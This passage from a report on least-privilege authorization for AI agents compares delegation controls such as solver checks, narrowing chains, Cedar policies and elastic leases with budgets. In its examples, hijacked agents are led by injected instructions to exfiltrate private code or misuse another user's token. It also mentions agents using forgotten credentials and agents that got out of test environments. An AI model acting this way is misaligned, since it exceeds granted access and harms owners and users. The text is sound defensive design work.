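With these precautions, this reply answers the objection for the upper bound, but only for the job reading of least privilege, because a sub-agent that needs last year's invoices may still receive access to all invoices. The owner must also know what the issuer can do, which is realistic inside one company, but agents increasingly work with agents that other companies run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that controls then move progressively beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys the agent.

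### Checking each credential as it is issued

The issuer could instead run the solver each time it receives a request for a session. An agent whose sessions last 15 minutes needs 96 of them a day, and the solver usually answers in a fraction of a second, so the checks would take little time. If the solver times out, the issuer should refuse the request.

This allows a tighter limit than a proof about the whole job. For the quarterly comparison, the owner could set a bound for the task:

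```
T:   allow   read   finance/invoices/2025/*
```

A session that can read all invoices is within *U* but exceeds *T*. The solver would return a counterexample such as `finance/invoices/2026/1042.pdf`, and the issuer would refuse the session.

Somebody has to supply the bound *T*, however. If the invoice agent writes both the session policy and the bound, an injected instruction can widen both, and the check will still pass. The bound could instead come from a list the owner has approved, with one entry for each kind of task. This works for routine jobs like the invoice agent's. For an assistant that takes arbitrary instructions, the owner would again have to approve each request or trust a model to interpret it.

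The result also applies only to the policies as they stood when the check ran. If a colleague edits the file store's policy ten minutes into the session, the issuer's check will not have covered the new rule. Shorter sessions reduce this risk by leaving less time for such edits. Rechecking open sessions after every edit would reduce it further, provided the issuer learns of the edit and can end a session early.

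OAuth tokens are harder to check than cloud sessions because a scope is only a label, and the code of the service that accepts it determines what it allows. Before a solver could compare a scope with *T*, somebody would have to write an exact description of what the scope allows and update it whenever the service changes. Rich Authorization Requests should be easier to translate because they can describe specific permissions.

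### Letting each delegation only narrow

In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo proposes a rule for whole chains. The person or program that starts a task selects some of its own permissions, *C₀*. Each later step may carry only permissions that the previous step carried:

*C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ*

Therefore, no step can use a permission missing from *C₀*, however long the chain is and whichever agents join it. An owner who proves that *C₀* stays within the upper bound does not have to examine the later steps, even if they involve sub-agents that nobody had planned when the task began.

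Gallo also requires each step to come with evidence that the previous step caused it. Suppose the invoice agent holds one token for a task from Marta and another for a task from Omar, who may read southern invoices. While answering Marta, it could use Omar's token to open a southern invoice. Tying the token to the agent's cryptographic key would not help, because the token is genuine and has not been stolen. With this proof of continuity, the file store would reject the request because it does not continue the task Omar started.

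The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, that the software checking it is sound, and that the starting permissions are right. Gallo leaves the construction of the evidence to a separate design. Somebody also has to translate permissions when services name them differently. If "read invoices" in one service becomes "read the whole drive" in another, the chain grants more access in practice, but Gallo treats this as a translation error, not a breach of the rule. A solver could check the translation in advance if it can analyse both services' policies.

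Narrowing permissions can also interrupt a sub-agent's work. If an invoice from 2025 refers to one from 2024, the sub-agent cannot recover the permission it lacks. It has to report back so that the invoice agent, which still has the permission, can start another sub-agent. Developers may avoid this inconvenience by having an agent give each sub-agent all its own permissions. Gallo's rule allows this because it does not require any step to drop permissions.

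In *Enforce least-privilege authorization in multi-agent AI chains using Cedar*, AWS warns that the scope of authorization can silently expand as agents delegate, even with role-based policies in place. AWS's design for chains of agents uses OAuth 2.0 to establish identities and three layers of Cedar policies to decide what is allowed, according to ThreatCluster's *Risks of Privilege Abuse in Multi-Agent AI Systems Highlighted* (2026).

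The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that systems like Cedar are open to confused deputy attacks because they base decisions on identity. This objection is strong if the policy can check only which agent made the last call, since that agent may have permissions unrelated to the current task. It is weaker if the policy can also check a verified record of the user and the call chain, which Transaction Tokens are meant to supply.

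Even when each step in a delegation chain narrows access, the sub-agents' combined permissions can allow harm. For example, if one sub-agent reads invoices and passes its notes to another that sends mail, a competitor's prices can still reach a supplier.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme that limits such combinations, as well as how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long. Its issuer applies these controls:

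- The *baseline* is the small set of permissions that the agent always has.
- The *envelope* is the most that the owner allows the agent to request.
- A *lease* gives the agent an extra permission for a limited time. In their example, it lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The *budget* pays for leases by the minute and refills slowly. If it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.
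- The *ceiling* lists combinations that the agent must never hold together.

In the main example, the ceiling rules out combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can send data or change something outside. A session that has touched any of these keeps the corresponding mark until somebody discards the agent's context, even if the lease has ended. The issuer raises the price of every lease as the session approaches the forbidden combination. If *φ* is the share of the combination already present, then:

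*multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)*

| Risky properties present | *φ* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| one of three | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| two of three | 2/3 | 3 |
| all three | 1 | none, because the issuer refuses |

Suppose a coding assistant has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, and has to repair a failing build. Permission to read the code has a weight of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5, so it uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write has a weight of 3 and opens a channel to the outside, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both permissions, so together they use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these rates before it chooses. If it reads first, asks for write access only when it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions as soon as it has finished, it uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it held both for 20 minutes.

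In a second scenario, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and each request uses more of its budget than the last because repetition adds to the amount deducted. It gets access to eight repositories before it has too little left for a ninth. When it tries to publish the code, the issuer refuses because that would complete the forbidden combination. The issuer refuses again when the agent retries after its access to the private code has ended, because the session still has the mark for sensitive data.

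The ceiling prevented the leak in this scenario, whatever the prices. The budget still let a hijacked agent read eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The budget does guarantee a limit on exposure, which is the weight of the extra permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, exposure in one hour cannot exceed 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 unless the owner approves more. That is enough to hold 15 read permissions for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier and the visible prices add no guarantee of their own, and that a disclosure can take seconds.

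The invoice agent's ordinary job would also exceed the ceiling because it combines all three properties. Suppliers' PDFs are untrusted input, the invoices contain confidential prices, and email is a channel to the outside. The owner would have to approve each message as an exception, or have trusted software remove the confidential content and pass the rest to a separate session for sending.

Elastic least privilege has been proposed but not evaluated. The two scenarios come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. They do not show whether agents will respond to the prices. The experiments with privilege labels suggest that many models would respond to some extent, but those experiments did not include a budget.

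Formal analysis could check much of the design. A solver can prove in advance that the envelope stays within the owner's upper bound. Leases, marks and the budget depend on history, as temporal rules do, so comparing single requests does not cover them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using a model checker to look for any sequence of requests that would make the issuer break its rules.

### What remains outside the proof

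Ending a permission does not erase what the agent learned by using it. If the sub-agent reads the bank loan, the text may remain in its context, its notes or a message to another agent after its session ends. The marks in elastic least privilege account for this within one session. They cannot track information that the agent passes to an unrelated principal, and they rely on the session's memory and caches being discarded along with it.

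Revoking a credential takes time because services may keep a cached copy of the token and requests already in progress may finish. Agents work so fast that a hijacked one may copy every invoice during even a brief delay. The exposure limit of 900 units would therefore need an allowance for this delay, which nobody has measured for this design.

An issuer can limit only the credentials it knows about. Parkinson and colleagues say their most demanding assumption is that the agent can use no others, because tool servers may hold tokens of their own. NIST notes that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more privileges. A policy analyser cannot discover such keys, so any proof depends on first searching the agent's machine and tool servers for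 them.

NIST gives the same warning about software vulnerabilities. If a flaw in the file store lets a request skip the access check, the agent can read payroll even though the policy forbids it and the solver's proof is correct. AI agents have already got out of test environments, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026. Isolating the agent in a container with few network connections gives some protection that does not depend on the access policy, though the container may have flaws too.

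Finally, an agent can do harm without exceeding its granted access. The invoice agent is allowed to write to every supplier, so a misunderstanding could lead it to tell all of them that the company will not pay. Verifying its identity would not prevent this because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a valid identity shows which program is making a request but not what the program will do next. Checking each call separately would not prevent it either, since each message is permitted. In a review of 89 sources on authorization for agents, Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps: limits on what many permitted calls add up to (aggregation) and enforcement at run time.

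A person asked to approve every message would get too many requests to read carefully. Requiring approval only when a message refuses payment, or when the agent has already written to several suppliers that day, would keep the number manageable.
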